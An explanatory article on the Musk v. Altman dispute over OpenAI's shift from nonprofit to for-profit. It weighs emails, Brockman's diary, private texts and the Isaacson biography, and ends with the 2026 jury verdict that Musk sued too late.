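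Musk next proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, and the others turned that down too. On 31 January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure" against Google, and three weeks later he said goodbye to the staff. Musk had paid many of the bills, and Altman testified that he felt Musk had "abandoned us" and that the staff worried about money and about whether Musk would take revenge. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), Altman also said that Musk had "demotivated" key researchers by ranking their accomplishments, and that morale rose after he left.

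### Musk's reply and Brockman's diary

Musk does not deny the talks. Quartz reports that he testified that he knew of early discussions about a for-profit structure, but that Altman assured him no conversion would happen. His strongest evidence from Altman is the reply to his 20 September ultimatum: "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) quotes a January 2026 ruling in which Judge Gonzalez Rogers wrote that Altman recommitted to that structure in conversation with Zilis, and that Brockman did so too. Brockman also emailed Musk in January 2018 that OpenAI must "try our best to remain a non-profit" to keep the moral high ground. But in the same email he mentioned that Altman was working on a new "fundraising structure" and asked Musk what he thought of it.

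The autumn 2017 entries in Brockman's private journal are the most damaging evidence against OpenAI. During the talks with Musk, he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" On 6 November he wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp". He also wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He predicted that converting would lead to a "very nasty fight", in which Musk would "correctly" say that "we weren't honest with him in the end". He added that taking the nonprofit from Musk and converting it without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

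OpenAI published longer extracts in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) and gave an innocent explanation. It said Musk had asked Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, promising not to quit for a time and agreeing not to poach staff. Brockman was working out whether they could honestly accept. He decided they could not, and they never did. Brockman testified that the "morally bankrupt" line was about whether to throw Musk off the board, which they decided against.

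This explanation suits the sentence about a lie, which reads naturally as Brockman warning himself not to tell one, but is less convincing for his prediction that Musk would "correctly" call them dishonest. OpenAI says Musk and his staff knew that Brockman and Sutskever preferred a for-profit company, but if so, it is hard to see what Brockman thought they were hiding. The company also says that "no one ever lied to Elon" and that nobody told him they had accepted his terms when they had not. The judge, however, was concerned with what they told him about keeping the nonprofit. She ruled that the notes "could be read to suggest" an intent to deceive and left the question to a jury, which did not decide it because it found that Musk had sued too late.

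Altman testified that none of the founders promised Musk they would never set up a for-profit arm. Sam Brunson, a professor of nonprofit law at Loyola University Chicago, thought Musk would need a promise of that kind. He told Roytburg (2026), in *Musk vs. Altman*, that donors generally cannot sue when a charity changes direction unless they can show that someone lied to get the gift. "Enthusiastic" describes Altman's attitude in September 2017 and is not a promise about 2019. The dates are also a problem for Musk, because his quarterly gifts of $5 million stopped after the talks failed, so the later assurances cannot have persuaded him to become a donor. He did keep paying OpenAI's rent until 2020.

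### "You're my hero"

Altman was much gentler with Musk in private than OpenAI's lawyers later were. On 9 February 2023 he asked Zilis whether it would be a "good idea for me to tweet something nice about Elon". The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Secretly Texted Musk’s Baby Mama for Help* prints the message, in which Altman said Musk had complained that he was missing from a photograph of OpenAI's first day. Within a week Altman posted that "society underestimates how much it owes Elon" for making people more ambitious. Musk published his "maximum-profit company" post a few days later.

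Altman texted Musk the next day, 18 February. *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) reproduces the exchange from the court record. Altman recalled a television interview in which Musk had described how hard it was to be attacked by his heroes. "You're my hero and that's what it feels like when you attack openai," he wrote. He admitted OpenAI had made mistakes, but said it had kept Google or anyone else from getting sole control of AGI. He doubted OpenAI would have existed without Musk, and said the public attacks "really fucking" hurt.

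Musk apologised, saying he did not mean to be hurtful, "but the fate of civilization is at stake". Altman agreed about the stakes and asked what OpenAI should do differently. He also said he could not see how attacks on Twitter helped civilization, and promised to make sure OpenAI's recruiting did not harm Tesla.

Altman's own words in these messages support Isaacson's account that he was "pained" by the attacks and believed Musk's concern was real. The messages also show a more calculating side of Altman that the Time excerpt lacks, since he had planned his public praise of Musk and checked it with someone close to him. His hurt could still be real, because people often flatter those whose approval they want, but he was also managing a powerful critic. He was not quite as "nonconfrontational" as Isaacson thought, as he told Musk plainly that the attacks were hurtful and probably useless.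 Musk comes out of the exchange a little better than in Isaacson's account, which includes the barrage of attacks but not his apology. However, less than four weeks later he was attacking OpenAI on Twitter again, and the week after that Altman called him a jerk.

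## Where the two accounts part, and what the evidence shows

In February 2023 Musk told Altman that he was attacking OpenAI because the fate of civilization was at stake. Three years later Altman told a jury that Musk was jealous of OpenAI's success. If jealousy of ChatGPT explains the attacks, Musk should have had little to complain about before OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022.

### Before and after ChatGPT

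| Date | What Musk did | Distance from the launch |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | Called OpenAI "essentially captured by Microsoft" | 26 months before |
| October 2022 | Texted Altman about a "bait and switch" | About a month before |
| December 2022 | Paused OpenAI's access to Twitter's data | Within a month after |
| 17 February 2023 | Called OpenAI a "maximum-profit company" | 11 weeks after |
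| 15 March 2023 | Asked in public whether the conversion was legal | 15 weeks after |
| February 2024 | Sued in state court in San Francisco | 15 months after |
| 5 August 2024 | Sued again in federal court | 20 months after |

The first two rows show that ChatGPT did not start the quarrel. In September 2020 few people outside the field had heard of OpenAI, and a $20 billion valuation provoked Musk's text of October 2022.

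ChatGPT's launch may still explain why Musk complained so much more. His first two complaints were two years apart, and the next three came within fifteen weeks of the launch. But Microsoft's $10 billion investment, which Musk gives as his reason for losing trust, falls in the same period. The dates fit both his explanation and OpenAI's claim that he could not bear to watch it succeed.

Musk's earlier attitude to the for-profit arm is more revealing. Local News Matters reports that OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy showed the jury documents indicating that Musk knew about the new company and considered investing in it. He decided against it, but said he was "supportive in spirit". So the for-profit arm did not anger him at first. That agrees with his testimony that he began as a supporter and lost faith as the sums grew. It also agrees with the account in OpenAI (2025), the company's counterclaims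 against him, that he declared the lab doomed and turned on it when he was proved wrong. In December 2018 he gave OpenAI little chance without billions of dollars a year, so he was probably not jealous of it then.

Musk's private messages from the autumn and winter of 2022 could settle the matter. According to Isaacson, Musk was already considering a rival on 2 December, so he had the idea either before ChatGPT or within 48 hours of seeing it.

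### Zilis's resignation and the $97.4 billion bid

On 25 February 2023, eight days after the "maximum-profit" post, Altman called Shivon Zilis to say she had to leave OpenAI's board because of what Musk, the father of her children, was doing. She texted a friend that day that she had to resign because "E's effort has become well known." The text became a defence exhibit at the trial, and it is the best evidence that Musk was a competitor in the month he summoned Altman. Isaacson mentions only briefly that Musk was thinking about a rival in December. By late February the project was far enough along for OpenAI to hear of it and act.

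In March, Musk had Isaacson leave his phone indoors, then told him on the patio in Austin that he was starting an AI company. OpenAI had already known for at least two weeks, and Zilis, who sat beside Musk during the conversation, had just lost her board seat over the new company.

Shivon Zilis had been in an awkward position for years. When Musk left the board in 2018, she asked him whether she should "stay close and friendly to keep information flowing" or begin to distance herself from the other founders. He told her to stay close. Altman invited her onto the board in 2020. In July 2022, when a news outlet was about to report that Musk was the father of her twins, she told Altman and Brockman, and the board decided she could stay. She testified that she did not discuss her board work with Musk. If that is true, he did not learn of the Microsoft deal from her. But she was among his closest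 advisers, and she voted for the deal, which he has called the moment when the other founders "stole the charity".

Zilis also had doubts about Altman. She told the jury that a proposal for OpenAI to buy energy from the fusion company Helion gave her a bad feeling in the pit of her stomach. Helion had not shown that it could produce power at scale, and both Altman and Brockman had money in it, though they had disclosed their interests and did not vote. Her testimony partly supported each side, but under cross-examination she conceded that she knew of no promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit or to do without a for-profit subsidiary.

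Two years later Musk tried to buy the OpenAI assets he said the others had stolen. On 3 February 2025 he texted Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, asking if he was open to "bidding on the OpenAI IP with me and some others". Zuckerberg had told him in December that Meta had written to California's attorney general in support of his lawsuit, so the two competitors already had a common interest in slowing OpenAI down. On 10 February Musk's lawyer sent OpenAI's directors a letter offering $97.375 billion for all the nonprofit's assets on behalf of a group of investors led by xAI. OpenAI rejected the offer.

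There is a respectable case for the bid. OpenAI was planning to restructure, and a large public offer made it harder to undervalue the nonprofit's assets. The nonprofit would also have received the money. But the bid is hard to reconcile with Musk's other objection, that people who want profits should not control AGI. Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging* (2026) points out that his partners in the bid were for-profit investors, and that he now pursues AGI inside SpaceX, a for-profit company he controls.

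OpenAI calls the offer a "sham bid" and part of a campaign of harassment. In August 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers found the counterclaims "sufficient" to go forward, according to The Hill's *Judge rejects Musk’s bid to dismiss OpenAI harassment claims*. That meant OpenAI had alleged enough to state a case; she did not decide whether the allegations were true. Rivalry is the more likely motive whether or not the bid was sincere, because Musk wanted either to get OpenAI's technology for a group led by his own company or to obstruct a competitor.

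Musk's long record of worry about AI counts against all this. He was warning about it in 2012, fell out with Larry Page over it, lobbied a president about it in 2015 and gave OpenAI tens of millions of dollars without asking for shares. None of that could have been a cover for xAI, which did not exist until 2023. But his concern about openness was less firm than his later posts suggest. In January 2016, less than a month after OpenAI's founding, Sutskever wrote to him that it should become "less open" as it got closer to building AI, and Musk answered, "Yup." His concern for safety had limits too. According to testimony reported by Piedmont Exedra, Musk called a young OpenAI researcher a "jackass" at a staff meeting when the researcher cautioned him that a race for AGI could be unsafe.

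Musk asked that any award go to OpenAI's charitable arm, but the timing of the request weakens it as evidence of principle. He made it in the second week of April, less than three weeks before jury selection, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accuses Musk of ‘Ambush’ as $100 Billion-Plus Trial Looms* (2026). According to OpenAI (2026), a court filing from April, a notice Musk filed on 16 January listed a single remedy, more than $100 billion, which the nonprofit would pay to him. On this account, he spent months seeking money from the charity he accused others of looting. OpenAI said he was trying "to recast his public narrative", but OpenAI is his opponent, and lawyers change remedies for many reasons.

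Musk's fear of AI was probably sincere, and he was also a rival by the time he confronted Altman. His weakest argument is his objection to private control of AGI. He raised it against Page, Hassabis, Altman and Microsoft, but he asked for majority control of OpenAI in 2017 and took control of xAI from the start. The earliest planning documents for xAI would show whether he considered making it a nonprofit and, if so, why he decided against it.

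### How far to trust the book

No independent account of the February 2023 meeting seems to have come out, even after a trial at which Musk and Altman both testified. The texts they exchanged on 18 February do not mention it. In them Altman asks what OpenAI should be doing differently, which would be odd if Musk had just told him in person, so the meeting may have happened later in the month; Isaacson does not give the day. The scene is plausible and matches what Musk was posting at the time, but Isaacson is the only source for it, and he does not say who described it to him. A calendar entry, the documents Altman brought or a sworn account from either man would be stronger evidence than anything now public.

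Only the stock offer can be checked against other evidence, and Isaacson's account of it is misleading. In the book, Altman makes the offer after Musk has challenged him, so it looks like an attempt to placate an angry founder. Altman may well have made it in February, but Isaacson's readers would not know that he was repeating an old offer.

Isaacson also repeats Altman's assurance that he was not a shareholder. Altman held no shares directly, but OpenAI said in a 2023 description of its structure that he had an indirect interest through a small investment by a fund of Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run. His stake in Helion gave him an interest in a possible supplier, not in OpenAI's profits. Neither amounts to "cashing in" on the scale Musk suspected. Brockman is the founder who fits that description, since he disclosed at the trial that his stake was worth about $30 billion,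 according to OPB.

Musk's numbers need more correction than Altman's. He claimed to have donated $100 million, more than two and a half times the sum established at the trial. Most of that sum reached OpenAI through a donor-advised fund that Musk had opened at Vanguard Charitable in 2014. Donors to such a fund give up ownership of the money and can only recommend where the charity sends it. OpenAI's lawyers put several years of the fund's rulebooks into evidence, presumably to argue that Musk could not attach conditions to money he no longer owned.

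The book's largest omission is from the autumn of 2017, when Musk negotiated for a for-profit OpenAI with himself in charge. Isaacson's account of the break goes straight from Musk's wish to fold OpenAI into Tesla to Altman's for-profit arm. Readers who don't know about the 2017 negotiations will find Musk's 2023 question to Altman much more damning than it was. Isaacson could not have quoted most of the documents, which became public only through the lawsuit. But Semafor had reported in March 2023 that Musk had tried and failed to take over OpenAI, and Isaacson was still adding material that July. The Time excerpt also leaves out Zilis's board seat, which was publicly known.

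When the book came out, Elizabeth Lopatto criticized Isaacson in The Verge for repeating what Musk told him without checking it. The corrected Starlink passage is an example, because Isaacson had heard Musk describe a decision and filled in the rest himself. The OpenAI passages may have the same problem. They are most reliable on events Isaacson witnessed, such as the scene on the patio, and least reliable on those from 2017 to 2019, which he learned about from people defending their own side.

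### A verdict about dates

On 18 May 2026, after 11 days of live testimony from more than 20 witnesses, a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Gonzalez Rogers was not bound by their finding, but she adopted it at once, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it, and dismissed his claims.

The trial covered three of the dozens of claims Musk had brought. He accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breach of charitable trust, meaning that they had used his gifts for a purpose other than the one he gave them for, and of unjust enrichment, meaning that they had profited unfairly as a result. He accused Microsoft of helping with the breach. The claim against Microsoft depended on the breach claim, so it failed when that claim did.

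Each claim had a cut-off date, counted back from the day Musk filed it. For the charitable trust claim, according to the website devtake, it was 5 August 2021, three years before he sued in federal court. The claim was too late if by then Musk knew, or had seen enough that he should have known, that OpenAI had wronged him. By that date OpenAI had announced its for-profit arm, Microsoft had announced its exclusive licence, and Musk had called OpenAI captured in a public post. That post is his best answer to the charge that he was merely jealous of ChatGPT, but in court it helped the other side because it showed him making the accusation almost four years before he filed.

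Musk answered that he had suspicions in 2020, that Altman calmed them, and that he learned the truth only from the $10 billion deal. On that view, the real wrong took place in January 2023 and he sued in time. The jurors gave no reasons, so we don't know which evidence persuaded them, but they must have thought he knew enough to sue well before that deal. After the verdict he wrote on X, "The only question is WHEN they did it!" The jury had just decided a similar question, about when he knew.

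The jurors did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had done anything wrong. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reports that the verdict form shows answers only to the questions about timing. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) went further, opening with the claim that the jury had "cleared" the defendants of breaching the trust, and The Decoder itself guessed that Musk's own plans for a for-profit company had swayed jurors. The form supports neither statement, because the jury could have returned the same verdict whether or not it believed what Musk said about Altman. The jury also never reached OpenAI's defence of "unclean hands", which bars a claimant whose own conduct in the matter was wrongful and which might have forced a finding on Musk's behaviour.

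The judge's earlier rulings come closest to a view of the merits, but they are inconclusive. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that when she refused in 2025 to block OpenAI's restructuring, she wrote that whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust "remains a toss-up". She called the emails he relied on "highly suggestive" but not enough. In January 2026 she found the evidence unclear and sent the question to a jury. Her praise for the jury's finding in May concerned only the dates. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, welcomed the result but accepted that it had not settled whether his clients had stayed true to their mission.

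Musk announced the day after the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. But a party can normally appeal only after the trial judge has decided the whole case, and Musk's remaining claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still undecided. His lawyer, Steven Molo, said he would ask the judge for permission to appeal before they were resolved. It is unclear where that request and the appeal stand in December 2026.

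Musk's appeal looks unlikely to succeed. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, said such findings can be appealed only in "a very rare circumstance", since the rule is usually clear. Appeal judges are also reluctant to second-guess a jury about what somebody knew and when. According to University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, they are likely to consider only a narrow legal point, perhaps when a reasonable person in Musk's place would have understood that OpenAI had changed. If Musk won on that point, he would still need a court to hear the accusation he made to Altman in February 2023, because none has yet ruled on it.
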